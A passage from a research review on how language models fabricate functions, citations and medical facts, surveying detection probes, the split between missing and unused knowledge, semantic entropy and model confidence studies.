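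Obeso and colleagues had more success with long answers. In Llama-3.3-70B, their probes for fabricated names, dates and citations reached an AUROC of 0.90 and also detected wrong answers to mathematical problems, which the training labels did not cover. This suggests that a detector generalises better when its training data are varied, perhaps because only patterns shared by several subjects remain useful. The experiment did not test transfer from one area to another, however, because the training answers already covered many subjects.

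### Reading answers and writing them

The most telling failure involves no change of subject at all. Lee, Seo and Lim (2026), in *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, gave models true and false answers to the same questions and compared the hidden states. Averaging the states for each group gives two points, and the line from one to the other is the mean shift:

$$\boldsymbol{\delta} = \boldsymbol{\mu}_{\text{false}} - \boldsymbol{\mu}_{\text{true}}$$

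A detector that used only the position along this line scored 0.834 on average across three models and three datasets, compared with 0.952 for a probe that used the whole hidden state. When Lee and colleagues removed this one direction, the detection score fell to 0.499.

They then compared the directions from different datasets, which covered common misconceptions (TruthfulQA), dialogue, and conversations based on a document. The cosine between two directions is 1 if they are the same and 0 if they are at right angles. It averaged 0.12 between datasets and 0.85 between two halves of TruthfulQA split by topic.

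Lee and colleagues argue from this that different types of hallucination have different directions. But the two halves of TruthfulQA also share a format and the same kind of labels, so we would expect a high cosine between them whether the direction depends on the type of error or on the format. The cosine of 0.12 is also small but above chance, since two random directions in a space of this size would average about 0.013.

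A small test on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct shows that the source of the answers can also matter. Lee and colleagues took the direction from answers they had supplied to TruthfulQA questions and applied it to 817 answers that the model wrote itself. It scored 0.477, compared with 0.815 on supplied answers in the base version of the model. It was also almost at right angles to the direction they calculated from the model's own answers. Both tests used the same model family, questions and subject.

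If a detector trained on text the model reads can fail on text the model writes, then a detector's failure to transfer from trivia to code is weak evidence that the two kinds of error have different causes. Naboulsi's general probe was trained on statements given to the model and tested on citations the model wrote, so both the source of the text and the task changed.

### How a shared cause can escape a detector

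Simple arithmetic shows how a shared signal can be present and still fail to transfer. Suppose that whenever a model lacks a fact, its hidden state moves one unit in the same direction, whether it is writing code or a reference. Suppose also that false code differs from true code by three units in another direction, perhaps because invented function names tend to be longer, and that false references differ from true ones by three units in yet another. If all these directions are at right angles, the cosine between the total shifts for code and references is

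$$\frac{1 \times 1}{\sqrt{1^2 + 3^2} \times \sqrt{1^2 + 3^2}} = 0.1$$

which is close to what Lee and colleagues measured between datasets.

In their data, the averages for true and false answers were about 1.5 standard deviations apart along the mean shift. If the separation were the same here and the rest of the variation were equal in all directions, a detector would score 0.86 in the area it was trained on. In the other area, the separation would shrink to 0.15 standard deviations and the score to 0.54. These scores are not far from the 0.783 and 0.563 that Vaddi and Vaddi report. A detector that used only the shared direction would score 0.63 in both areas, but training on code alone would not produce such a detector, because the other pattern in false code is much stronger.

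This example shows that low transfer scores are compatible with such a shared signal, though it doesn't show that one exists. It also shows that training on several areas at once would be a better way to look for one.

### Thresholds and model size

A detector can also rank answers well in a new area and still classify them poorly. The classifier that Cavus and colleagues trained on NQ-Open ranked BioASQ answers well, with an AUROC of 0.809, but its cut-off between "true" and "false" was in the wrong place, so its balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on true and on false answers) was only 0.540, close to guessing.

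How far a detector's flags can be trusted also depends on how often the model fabricates. Suppose a detector flags 80% of false items and 10% of true ones. If 35% of a model's packages are invented, about 81% of the flagged packages will be invented, but if only 2% are, the figure falls to 14%. *HalluScan* (Cherif, 2026) found that the rate of false output from four small models differed 37-fold between three subjects. Three of the six detection methods in the study gave higher suspicion scores to correct answers than to false ones.

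Many of the transfer tests used models with 8 billion parameters or fewer, and larger models may differ. The H-neurons of Llama-3.3-70B detected 96.7% on NonExist, while those of Llama-3.1-8B failed. Lee and colleagues tested 25 models with up to 70 billion parameters and found that detection within a dataset generally improved with size, up to an AUROC of nearly 0.98, but this doesn't show that transfer also improves. Vaddi and Vaddi found no clear link between model size and how much detection worsened when the task changed, within the range of sizes they tested.

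### When transfer succeeds

Successful transfer can also mislead, by suggesting a shared cause where there may be none. *Grounding Probes* (2026) tested probes for detecting answers that a given document doesn't support. The probes read the hidden states of a separate "observer" model as it read the answer, not those of the model that wrote it. Without retraining, they scored between 0.837 and 0.943 on another set of questions and answers, but did worse on dialogue and summaries.

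Such a probe must rely on something visible in the answer and the document, because the process that produced the error took place in a different model. A probe on the hidden states of the model that wrote the answer might do the same, since that model also processes its own answer as text. So if one probe caught both invented papers and invented functions, it might be detecting how made-up names look rather than what causes models to make them up.

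This objection applies less to the transfer from trivia to biomedicine, because the classifiers were also compared with random neurons, which process the same text. But random neurons are a weak comparison if the relevant information about the text is concentrated in a few neurons. A classifier given only the words of the answer would be a better comparison.

### The missing experiment

A more decisive test would use one large model whose weights are available and compare inventions with other inventions, and wrong details with other wrong details.

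| Area | Invention | Wrong detail | Source for the labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | A function that the library doesn't have | A setting that a real function doesn't accept | The library's documentation |
| References | A paper that doesn't exist | The wrong authors for a real paper | Databases, then a person |
| Medicine | A drug or trial that doesn't exist | The wrong dose of a real drug | Approved prescribing information |

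The model would write every answer itself, in the same short format, with one checkable item in each. The researchers would read the hidden state just before the item begins and again at its last token. The earlier reading matters most for the question of causes, because the model hasn't written the false name yet, so the probe can't learn what it looks like. Refusals would form a separate group.

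Labels are easiest to get right in code. *Hallucination Inspector* (2026) describes a program that checks code against a list of a library's real functions. GPT-5-mini, given the same job in that study, approved broken code and rejected valid code. References are harder to label. Naboulsi's automatic database search matched a person's labels on only 46% of a sample, mostly because it couldn't distinguish nonexistent papers from papers the databases don't cover. For medicine, it would be best to start with doses that have a single official answer and leave out cases like the toddler on dialysis.

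Each test should contain about 500 false and 500 true items, so that chance would rarely move a useless detector's score by more than 0.04. Collecting enough invented items could be the main difficulty with a large model. In *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026), a DeepSeek model with 6.7 billion parameters invented 12.6% of the Python packages it named. At that rate, a model would have to name about 4,000 packages to produce 500 invented ones. At a rate of 1%, it would have to name 50,000.

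The most important control would be to change the format within one area, by training a probe on wrong doses in sentences and testing it on wrong doses in tables. If the probe failed on the tables, we could infer nothing about causes from its failure on invented functions. If it worked on tables but not on functions, that would be fairly good evidence that the two errors involve different signals. A probe trained on two areas together and tested on the third could also pick up a weak shared signal that training on a single area would miss.

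The last step would be to silence the neurons that predict invented functions, then count the model's invented papers, wrong doses, correct answers and refusals. If all three kinds of fabrication fell and the model gave as many correct answers as before, that would be much stronger evidence of a shared internal cause than any AUROC.

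## Does the model lack the fact or fail to use it?

Researchers can also sort fabrications by whether the model has the right fact stored. A model that never learned a drug's dose can only guess it, but a model that did learn the dose may still write a different one. If this distinction matters more than the subject, a wrong dose may have more in common with an invented function than with another wrong dose.

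Experiments on general knowledge have found both kinds of error. How common each is depends heavily on the model, the task and the definition of "knowing". Of the three areas, only medicine has counts of both, and those counts mostly concern diagnoses rather than fabricated facts.

### Asking the same question in different ways

Researchers can't look up a fact in a model's weights, so they have to infer from its answers whether it has the fact. *HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025) did this with general-knowledge questions and three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. Each model answered each question six times, once with its most likely answer and five times with some randomness. The paper counted a fact as known if all six answers were right and as missing if none were. Fewer than 6% of questions got a mix of right and wrong answers.

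The models then answered the known questions again, this time with different opening text. One opening asked for accuracy, one imitated a hesitant user, one described a student who only needed to pass a test, and one gave ordinary instructions for an assistant. The models now got between 4% and 14% of them wrong. For example, Llama-3.1-8B had correctly named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal. After an instruction to be "truthful and meticulously accurate", it answered "the Arctic fox".

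Simhi and colleagues call this division the knowledge axis of their framework, whose other axis is certainty. They tested it with steering, which changes a model's hidden states without giving it new facts. Steering towards the pattern of true answers corrected 13% to 21% of errors on questions where the model had the fact, but only 5% to 7% where it seemed to lack it. The two groups therefore differ, although steering left most errors in both uncorrected.

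Different models also made mostly different errors. When two models both knew the answers, their lists of errors had an overlap of only 0.09 to 0.16, where 1 would mean identical lists. If these errors came from something the models' training texts share, such as the rarity of certain facts, I would expect more overlap.

The results also depend on how strictly researchers define a known fact. On one of the two question sets, Llama knew the answers to 66% of the questions and lacked the answers to 31%. With the ordinary assistant instructions, it got 5% of the known questions wrong. If it got all the questions it lacked answers to wrong, only about a tenth of its errors were on facts it knew. A looser test, which counted a fact as known after one right answer to any of several rewordings, could put more errors in the known group, but that one right answer might be luck. Requiring six right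 answers out of six may exclude facts that the model knows but recalls unreliably.

### Knowing both facts and still choosing wrongly

A stricter test is to ask the model for the underlying facts separately, then ask a question that requires combining them. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Hu, Tong and colleagues, 2026) uses 2,925 questions about pairs of similar scientists. Each question gives a description that fits both scientists, then adds a fact that rules one of them out. In the paper's illustration, the candidates are Albert Einstein and Enrico Fermi, and the question describes a physicist who did not formulate special relativity.

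The models had no internet access and saw only the two names and the description. Hu and colleagues also asked the models two separate questions about the deciding fact, one for each scientist. In the table, "both facts known" means the model answered both questions correctly.

| Model and reasoning level | Error rate, both facts known (%) | Error rate, otherwise (%) | Share of all errors with both facts known (%) |
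|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, low | 19.0 | 39.7 | 60.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, high | 2.6 | 28.9 | 36.3 |
| DeepSeek V3.2, off | 34.5 | 41.3 | 55.1 |
| DeepSeek V3.2, on | 6.0 | 27.9 | 45.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, low | 2.0 | 19.1 | 78.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, high | 2.6 | 27.3 | 80.4 |
| GPT-5.2, low | 7.9 | 34.5 | 57.6 |
| GPT-5.2, high | 6.3 | 37.2 | 53.0 |

With low reasoning, Claude made 699 errors, and 60.66% of them came on questions where it had answered both underlying questions correctly. Missing knowledge is a poor explanation for those errors. But knowing both facts still halved Claude's error rate. Claude knew both facts for 76% of all the questions, so if knowledge had made no difference, about 76% of the errors would have been on those questions.

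The last column is even more misleading for Gemini. About 80% of its 92 errors with high reasoning were on known facts, but only because it knew both facts for nearly 98% of the questions. The first column is a better measure of how often a model fails to use what it knows.

More reasoning cut Claude's error rate by a factor of seven when it knew both facts, but only by about a quarter otherwise. DeepSeek's results were similar. We would expect this if reasoning mainly helps a model apply facts it already has. GPT-5.2 and Gemini changed much less, though, and Gemini got slightly worse.

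Hu and colleagues also point out that Claude got both underlying questions wrong in only 1.3% of its errors. That figure understates the role of missing knowledge, because a model that lacks just one of the two facts may have to guess, and Claude got exactly one question wrong in another 38% of the errors. It may also have answered some of the underlying questions correctly by luck.

When Hu and colleagues put both scientists' profiles in the prompt, Claude's errors fell from 699 to 5. Many of the original errors were on facts that Claude could state when asked directly, so the profiles must have helped even where it already had the facts. We therefore can't conclude that the model lacked a fact just because a document corrects the error.

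### Does a common association crowd out the right answer?

Hu and colleagues explain these errors by competition between a shortcut, such as the link between relativity and Einstein, and the correct path through the clue. In simplified notation, their theorem is

$$\frac{P(\text{shortcut answer})}{P(\text{correct answer})} \gtrsim \frac{\pi_s}{\pi_c} \times \frac{q_s}{q_c}$$

Here π<sub>s</sub> and π<sub>c</sub> measure how common the shortcut and the correct path are in the training text, and *q<sub>s</sub>* and *q<sub>c</sub>* measure how reliably each leads to its own answer. If the shortcut is 20 times as common and both are equally reliable, the model is about 20 times as likely to answer "Einstein" as "Fermi".

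If this is right, these errors also come from training statistics, but from what is common in the text rather than what is rare. The theorem only weakly supports that view, because it assumes that the prompt doesn't change the balance between the two paths. A model that correctly accounted for the words "did not" would violate this assumption. Hu and colleagues call the assumption a simplification, and say that a model may avoid the error if it has seen the competing cues together in training.

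Their data also rule out the simplest version of the theory, in which models prefer the more famous name. With low reasoning, Claude was wrong 17.4% of the time when the wrong scientist was the more famous one, and 34.2% of the time otherwise. Every other model setting showed the same pattern. Hu and colleagues suggest that the shortcut is a link between a person and a particular award, institution or field. They couldn't test this because the companies don't publish their models' training text.

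### Errors linked to the name

Cheang and colleagues make a related distinction between "associated" errors, which depend strongly on the name in the prompt, such as Chicago for Obama's birthplace, and "unassociated" errors, which don't. This doesn't quite match the distinction between known and missing facts, because they didn't check whether the model could give the right answer in another setting.

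Associated errors, which are based on a real association, become more common as subjects become more popular. For the least popular subjects, 5% of LLaMA-3-8B's answers were correct, 1% were associated errors and 94% were unassociated errors. For the most popular, the figures were 52%, 14% and 34%. More training text about a subject may therefore reduce errors overall while increasing the number of associated errors.

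The model produces correct answers and associated errors in much the same way. Early layers gather information about the name, middle layers carry it to the end of the prompt, and late layers turn it into an answer. In unassociated errors, much less information travels from the name, so the hidden states at the end of the prompt are fairly similar across questions. Their average cosine similarity is about 0.5, compared with 0.2 for correct answers and associated errors. This probably makes unassociated errors easier to detect.

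The difference also affects training, because a fix for one kind of error can fail to carry over to the other even when the questions are of the same type. After Cheang and colleagues taught LLaMA to decline questions on which it had made unassociated errors, it declined only 28% of new questions with associated errors and 29.5% of the questions it had previously answered correctly, so the training gave no protection against associated errors. When they trained it on associated errors instead, it declined only 23.5% of the questions with unassociated errors.

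The boundary between the two kinds of error is somewhat arbitrary, because the threshold was the average for correct answers, and many correct answers must also fall below it. With a lower threshold, more errors would have counted as associated.

Errors on Hu and colleagues' questions are also hard to detect from the model's hidden states or uncertainty. In Llama-3.1-8B, six detectors that used only these signals had AUROCs between 0.53 and 0.66. A checker that compared the answer with both scientists' profiles reached 0.987.

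### Medicine

Many medical errors involve facts that a model almost certainly has. *Clinical AI Cough Test Exposes Timeline Reasoning Failures* describes models that attributed a patient's dry cough to an ACE inhibitor, a type of blood-pressure drug. These drugs often cause coughs, but the order of events in the prompt ruled out this explanation. Some models still got it wrong when told to build a timeline.

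Many medical errors appear to occur when a model has the relevant facts but fails to use them. *Medical Hallucinations in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare* (2025) tested 11 models on seven tasks. Asking for step-by-step reasoning reduced errors in 86.4% of the comparisons. Physicians attributed 64% to 72% of the remaining errors to faulty reasoning about causes or time rather than gaps in knowledge. General-purpose models did better than models with extra medical training. The median share of responses free of fabrication was 76.6% for the general-purpose models and 51.3% for the medical ones. The extra medical training apparently did not make up for weaker general abilities.

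But the choice of tasks can raise the share of reasoning errors. In one part of the study, physicians marked answers about 20 published hospital cases. The models had to put events in order, interpret laboratory results and suggest diagnoses. For the first two tasks, most of the necessary facts are in the case report, so a gap in the model's knowledge is unlikely to cause an error. One model, for instance, left out a raised lactate level that the report gave. A review, *Artificial intelligence hallucinations in large language models for medical education and healthcare*, also advises caution about the 64% figure because it comes from one study and one dataset.

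*Multiple large language models versus experienced physicians in diagnosing challenging cases* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2025) attributed an even smaller share of the better models' errors to missing knowledge. The study gave seven models 67 difficult cases four times each and sorted the 928 wrong responses by apparent cause. Lack of knowledge accounted for 32.3% of the errors by Gemini 1.0 Pro and 19.3% of those by GPT-3.5, but only 4.2% for GPT-4o and none for Claude 3.5 Sonnet or Claude 3 Opus. The better models' errors came mostly from ignoring or misinterpreting important clues.

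Five physicians attributed 64.3% of their own errors to a lack of knowledge. The comparison with models is uneven because a physician can remember not having heard of a disease, while the raters had to infer a model's knowledge from its answer. If a model's answer doesn't account for a symptom, the model may lack the fact that the symptom matters.

*The Knowledge-Reasoning Dissociation* (Jullien, Valentino and Freitas, 2025) tested knowledge more directly. One item describes a woman with severe kidney disease who takes 1,000 mg of the diabetes drug metformin twice a day. The model has to decide whether this supports, contradicts or leaves open a statement that the treatment will have several benefits, including protecting her kidneys. A separate true-or-false item states that the dose is unsafe because her kidney disease greatly increases the risk of lactic acidosis, a dangerous build-up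 of acid. Across six models and four types of problem, average accuracy was 91.8% on the separate items and 25% on the main ones.

I doubt that the real gap is this large. The separate item mentions the danger, so the model only has to recognise a fact it would have to recall for the main item. Some of the labels are also questionable. For studies without a comparison group, the expected answer is that the results contradict a claim that the drug works. But such results leave the claim open, and Jullien and colleagues describe one response along these lines as correct. With only ten examples of each type of problem, a few doubtful labels could matter a lot.

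These results are also hard to use as an explanation for wrong medical facts, because a wrong diagnosis is often an error of judgement with no invented fact in it. Yang and colleagues recorded fabrications separately and found them in 685 of 1,876 responses, often as invented details that supported the diagnosis. Yet responses with fabrications were hardly more likely to contain a wrong diagnosis (the correlation was between 0 and 0.13, depending on the model). Wrong diagnoses and made-up details therefore seem to be largely separate problems, and the low share of missing knowledge among wrong diagnoses may not apply to made-up details.

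Missing knowledge does seem important for some specific drug facts. In Rayeed and colleagues' multiple-choice test, small models scored barely above chance on contraindications. Giving a dose for a toddler on dialysis is probably more like recalling a contraindication than making a diagnosis. Hambrick and colleagues would have had to ask Claude separately for the standard meropenem dose per kilogram to find out whether it lacked the dose or failed to use it.

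### Code

A model may invent a function even when it knows the correct one. Pandas users often load JSONL files, so a model that writes the nonexistent `read_jsonl` may well give the right call, `read_json` with `lines=True`, when asked directly how to load one. In that case, the model would have followed the common pattern of `read_csv` and `read_excel` despite knowing the right call. If it gave the wrong call both times, missing knowledge would be the better explanation.

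*CodeHalu* (Tian, Yan and colleagues, 2025), the most detailed classification of code errors, doesn't distinguish between a model lacking a fact and failing to use it. They ran programs from 17 models and sorted the failures into mapping, naming, resource and logic errors, each with two subtypes. The table shows where a model could have found the right information for five of the eight subtypes.

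| Subtype (category) | Typical error | Where the right information is |
|---|---|---|
| External source (naming) | Importing a module that does not exist | Stored knowledge |
| Identity (naming) | Using an undefined variable or a property that an object lacks | The program itself, or stored knowledge |
| Data compliance (mapping) | Passing a value of the wrong type | The program, or stored knowledge |
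| Structure access (mapping) | Reading a dictionary key that is not there | The program or its input |
| Logic deviation (logic) | Code that runs but gives the wrong result | Mostly the task description |

Identity errors are the hardest group to classify. They include calls to functions that don't exist, such as `pandas.read_jsonl`, and uses of variables that the model forgot to define a few lines earlier. The invented function could come from missing knowledge, but the undefined variable can't, because everything the model needed was in its own program. Wrong settings are also ambiguous, since a model may never have learned which settings a function accepts, or it may know them and mistake what kind of data it is passing.

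Tian and colleagues suggest different causes for the categories, such as poor knowledge of external libraries for naming errors and losing track of variables for mapping errors. They didn't test these explanations by asking the model for the facts separately.

Tian and colleagues chose the samples for each error type because many models had made that type of error on them, so the error rates also don't show what share of errors in ordinary programming each type makes up. On the samples for external-source errors, ten of the 17 models made none, while LLaMA-2-7B's rate was 71.1%. For logic deviation, every model's rate was between 78% and 100%. The problems came from a collection of programming exercises, which probably need few unusual packages, and all the models are from 2024 or earlier.

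Stored knowledge is usually irrelevant when a model misreads a software project and calls a function that isn't in the project's own files, because the model could only have learned about private code from those files. The website agent that tried to use a search box missing from its list of options made the same kind of mistake. So did several models in another test by Hu and colleagues, which used 500 everyday questions. One example is whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. Many models recommend walking, although the car has to be there. Error rates ranged from 3.6% for Gemini to 36.4% for DeepSeek.

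### Citations

Missing knowledge could explain both invented papers and blends of two real papers, though blends look more like confusion between facts the model has. A blend does suggest that the model has stored something about each paper, as with the faulty reference to "Generative adversarial networks", but it may have stored only fragments. A model that has learned a title and a first author, but not the co-authors, could fill the gap with names from another paper.

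Invented papers can also contain a lot of real information. The author list on the invented *Annual Review* paper might well count as what Cheang and colleagues call an associated error, since those researchers have published together. The model may also have learned about a real paper on the same subject that it could have cited.

Claude 3.5 Haiku's false answer about Andrej Karpathy, which named a real paper by other people, would be easier to classify. If the model can list that paper's authors when asked, it had the information it needed to reject its answer. If it can't, it may have given the title only because it associates it with his field.

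The labels "outright invention" and "blend" in Ansari's sample describe the references, not what information the model had, so they don't establish that inventions come from missing knowledge and blends from unused knowledge. Ansari also didn't know which models had produced the references, so nobody could test those models to find out.

### Does the mix differ between areas?

Whether a model lacks a fact or fails to use it probably varies by field, but the evidence is weak. The medical studies report large shares of reasoning errors, while invented packages and papers seem to depend more on what the model has stored. However, the tasks also differ, since most of the medical ones supply a case report and a typical request for references supplies only a topic. If researchers gave models a whole software project and asked them to find a fault, the errors might look much more like those in diagnosis.

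The mix of missing and unused knowledge varies at least as much within medicine. Missing knowledge accounted for almost none of the better models' errors on difficult diagnoses, but it seems to explain most of the small models' errors on contraindications. Among Yang and colleagues' models, it accounted for about a third of the errors in weaker models and none in stronger ones. As models learn more facts, unused knowledge should account for a larger share of the remaining errors, in code and citations as well as in medicine. Today's leading models may therefore have a different mix from any of the models in these studies.

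For a fair comparison, researchers could collect wrong code settings, wrong authors and wrong doses from the same model, then ask it for each correct fact separately, in several wordings that don't give away the answer. The facts would need to be about equally common in training text, since otherwise a difference between areas might only reflect how well known the chosen facts were. A nonexistent paper has no true authors to recall, so for inventions researchers could instead ask the model to name a real paper or function that would have met the original request.

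## Does low confidence give fabrication away in all three areas?

A model should be less confident when it guesses a fact than when it has the fact stored. If low confidence accompanied invented functions, invented papers and wrong doses, a single warning system could cover all three areas.

Low confidence exposes many fabrications in each area, but models also make some errors in each with apparent confidence. The split is clearest in code, where about two-fifths of invented package names reappeared every time researchers repeated the requests that had produced them, and about as many never reappeared. Even a name that always reappears doesn't necessarily reflect a stable false belief, because several models usually answer correctly when asked whether the packages they invented exist.

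### Three ways to measure confidence

Token probabilities are the most direct measure of confidence. Multiplying them together gives the probability of the whole answer, but different wordings of the same answer split the probability between them. A model that always names Paris as the capital of France might write "Paris" half the time and "It's Paris" the other half, so neither wording would get more than 50%.

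Researchers can also ask the model to state its confidence as a number. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that these numbers followed accuracy more closely in reasoning models than in ordinary chat models. The chat models gave a multiple of 5% in 91.4% of their answers, compared with 61.1% for the reasoning models. On a test with four levels of difficulty, the models adjusted their confidence too little as the difficulty changed.

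The remaining measure is agreement. Researchers ask the same question several times, with some randomness in the answers, and check how often they match. This doesn't require access to the model's probabilities, which some companies don't provide.

A model can be well calibrated even if its confidence doesn't help identify which of its answers are wrong. If a model states 80% confidence in every answer and is right 80% of the time, it is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence detects errors with an AUROC of 0.5, no better than chance.

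### Semantic entropy

The best-known measure of agreement comes from Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*. They wanted to detect what they call confabulations, answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, so that asking again may well produce a different one. In one of their examples, a model asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib sometimes gives the right answer, a mutated protein called KRAS G12C, and sometimes answers G12D.

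In the simplest version of the method, the model answers the question several times. Another language model then puts two answers in the same group if each implies the other, so that different wordings of one answer count together. The semantic entropy is

$$SE = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$$

where *p<sub>i</sub>* is the share of answers in group *i*. Suppose a model answers the sotorasib question ten times, with six answers of G12C and four of G12D. The semantic entropy is −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.4 ln 0.4), or about 0.67. The table compares this with three other possible results.

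| Ten answers | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|
| All G12C (right) | 0 |
| Six G12C, four G12D | 0.67 |
| Ten different targets | 2.30 |
| All G12D (wrong) | 0 |

If the ten right answers in the first row were all worded differently, entropy calculated over wordings would be 2.30, as high as for ten different targets. Grouping the answers by meaning removes this false alarm. The full version of the method also weights each answer by its token probabilities, but Farquhar and colleagues found that simple counting worked about as well.

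The last row shows the method's main weakness. Ten identical wrong answers get the same score as ten identical right ones, because the method measures only whether the answers agree. Farquhar acknowledged this in a news release from the University of Oxford (2024): "If an LLM makes consistent mistakes, this new method won't catch that." For example, a model that learned from its training text that magnet therapy works for arthritis would probably repeat the claim each time and score near zero.

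Farquhar and colleagues tested six models with 7 to 70 billion parameters on five sets of questions, including the biomedical set BioASQ. Semantic entropy detected wrong answers with an average AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy based on wording. The wrong answers included consistent errors, so the method would probably score higher if tested only on arbitrary guesses.

Raveendran, Baskarakurukkal and colleagues (2026), in *Embedding Semantic Entropy*, used the same five sets of questions but grouped answers by a numerical measure of similarity instead of checking whether each implies the other. Detection got only slightly worse. Answers to biomedical questions can vary widely. When Farquhar and colleagues asked LLaMA 2 Chat 70B what a protein called STARD10 does, its answers included regulating a growth pathway, the cell's internal skeleton, genetic recombination and the breakdown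 of fats. STARD10 actually carries fats between membranes.

Doses would be harder to group by meaning than protein functions. In one of the tests, semantic entropy flagged a correct answer because some answers gave a full date and others only the year. Similarly, "100 mg per kilogram a day" and "1,000 mg a day" are the same dose only for a child who weighs 10 kg.

In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (2024), a blog post from their research group, OATML, the researchers write that they would not expect "the same mechanism" behind "different ways to be wrong". They expect errors learned from bad training data to need a different remedy from arbitrary guesses. This divides errors by mechanism, and both kinds could occur in code, citations and medicine.

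### Certain and wrong about a known fact

Consistent errors needn't come from bad training data or missing knowledge. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues, 2025) showed that a model can give a wrong answer with high certainty even when it can answer the same question correctly. In *HACK*, Simhi and colleagues measured how often this happens with general-knowledge questions. They used three measures of certainty: the probability of the answer's first token, the gap between that probability and the next most likely token's, and semantic entropy. For each measure, they set the cut-off for "certain" where it best separated right answers from wrong ones.

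Between 9% and 43% of the errors on known facts were made with high certainty, depending on the model, the questions and the measure. But these high-certainty errors are a small share of all answers. When certainty is measured by token probability, they occurred on roughly 1% of the trivia questions that Mistral-7B could answer, and on 3% to 4% of those it could answer in a harder set based on Google searches.

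These errors don't seem to be random. When Simhi and colleagues changed the instructions before the question, the model tended to make the same high-certainty errors again. On the harder questions, with certainty measured by token probability, 26% to 41% of these errors overlapped between two sets of instructions, compared with 5% to 14% for equally large random samples of errors. Methods that make a model abstain when its certainty is low also did much worse on these errors than on errors in general, but that is almost true by definition, because these are errors the model made with high certainty.

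The study did not cover code, references or medicine, but it shows that low confidence and missing knowledge are different things, even within one type of question.

### Asking who wrote an invented paper

One way to test whether a model has invented a citation is to ask it several times who wrote the paper. In *Do Language Models Know When They're Hallucinating References?*, Agrawal, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) reasoned that the model should name the same authors each time if it has learned about the paper, and different ones if it made the paper up. They compare the repeated questioning to a detective interviewing witnesses separately.

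Researchers asked each of six models for five titles on each of 200 computer science topics. They counted a title as invented if a web search for its exact words found nothing. Four experts checked a sample of these labels and agreed with at least 99% of them. GPT-4 invented 46.8% of its titles, and the other models invented between 59.6% and 76.7%. All six models are more than three years old.

The model then answered "Who wrote this?" for each title in three separate sessions and estimated how much the author lists overlapped. Agrawal and colleagues also asked it directly, ten times, whether the paper existed and calculated the share of "yes" answers. For GPT-4, author overlap had an AUROC of 0.878, and the best version of the direct question had 0.887. The author question worked better for ChatGPT and the largest Llama 2 model, and combining the two methods worked best for every model.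 Neither method was effective for the smallest Llama 2 model.

So GPT-4's answers revealed a lot about which of its references were invented. Agrawal and colleagues conclude that the problem may lie partly in how models generate text, not only in what they learn in training. This is reasonable for the inventions that GPT-4 could detect, but it missed some because its answers about them were consistent. For the invented title "Introduction to Operations Research and Decision Making", GPT-4 named Hillier and Lieberman as the authors in all three sessions. They wrote a real book called *Introduction to Operations Research*.

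A check based on authors is also likely to make the opposite mistake and flag real but obscure papers as invented. Niimi's results suggest that a model often learns the title of a little-cited paper but not its co-authors.

### Package names that come back

Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2024) ran the largest study of invented code, *We Have a Package for You!*. They collected 576,000 samples of Python and JavaScript from 16 models and asked the models which packages each task needed. Of the 2.23 million packages the models recommended, 440,445 (19.7%) did not exist. These included 205,474 distinct names. The average rate of invented packages was 5.2% for commercial models and 21.7% for open ones.

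Spracklen and colleagues took 500 prompts that had produced an invented package and ran each one ten more times. In 43% of cases, the same invented name appeared in all ten runs, and in 39% it never appeared again. In the other 18%, it appeared in some of the runs. Semantic entropy would probably catch many of the names that never returned, but it would miss those that appeared in every run.

The 43% applies to the invented names that users encounter, not to every name a model might invent, because a name that appears in every run is ten times as likely to enter the sample as one that appears in a tenth of runs. Still, the result rules out unlucky token choices as the main explanation. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* supports this conclusion. Across its eight models, 19.3% of Python packages were still invented when the software always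 picked the most probable token, compared with 24.7% under ordinary sampling.

Spracklen and colleagues also asked four models "Is [package name] a valid Python package?" to test whether they could recognise invented packages. GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-3.5 and a DeepSeek model identified their own inventions with more than 75% accuracy. CodeLlama did worse because it called most packages valid.

Spracklen and colleagues interpret this as a sign that models have some understanding of their own patterns of error. But the models recognised other models' inventions about as well as their own, and GPT-4 Turbo did slightly better on the others' (0.91 against 0.89 on both measures of accuracy). The question may just prompt a model to use what it has learned about real packages, whichever model produced the name.

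If a model gives the same false name ten times and then answers "no" when asked whether it exists, the error comes more from the act of writing code than from stored knowledge. Spracklen and colleagues did not report whether the names that came back every time were also the ones the models classified as false. This matters because only a name that a model both repeats every time and classifies as real looks like a stable false belief.

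Different models also invent some of the same package names. Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, repeated the study with five newer models in April 2026 and checked the names against the live package indexes in November. Between 3.6% and 5.0% of the packages the models mentioned did not exist, and 104 of the invented names came from all five models. These 104 are under 5% of the 2,282 distinct invented names but account for about 42% of all mentions of non-existent packages.

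Five models from four companies would be unlikely to invent so many of the same package names if each were guessing at random. Churilov suggests that online tutorials may refer to packages by informal names, or that all the models may extend the same naming conventions. More than half of the shared names differ from a real package's name by one character.

The measurement can also produce some of the agreement. An earlier version of Churilov's list included 26 names that models had used correctly, because the name a programmer imports can differ from the name of the package that contains it.

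### Confidence on medical questions

The studies of medical questions mostly measure stated confidence. In *When Confidence Fails*, Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues (2026) gave five models 500 multiple-choice questions from Indian medical entrance exams. They set the threshold for high confidence at 80%. The last column of the table, calculated from their results, shows how many of each model's errors came with high confidence.

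| Model | Right answers (%) | Average stated confidence (%) | Share of errors with high confidence (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 82.8 | 80.9 | 20 |
| GPT-4o | 78.4 | 90.9 | 83 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 70.6 | 90.1 | 84 |
| LLaMA-3-8B | 75.0 | 90.8 | 89 |
| Mistral-7B | 49.8 | 98.7 | 99 |

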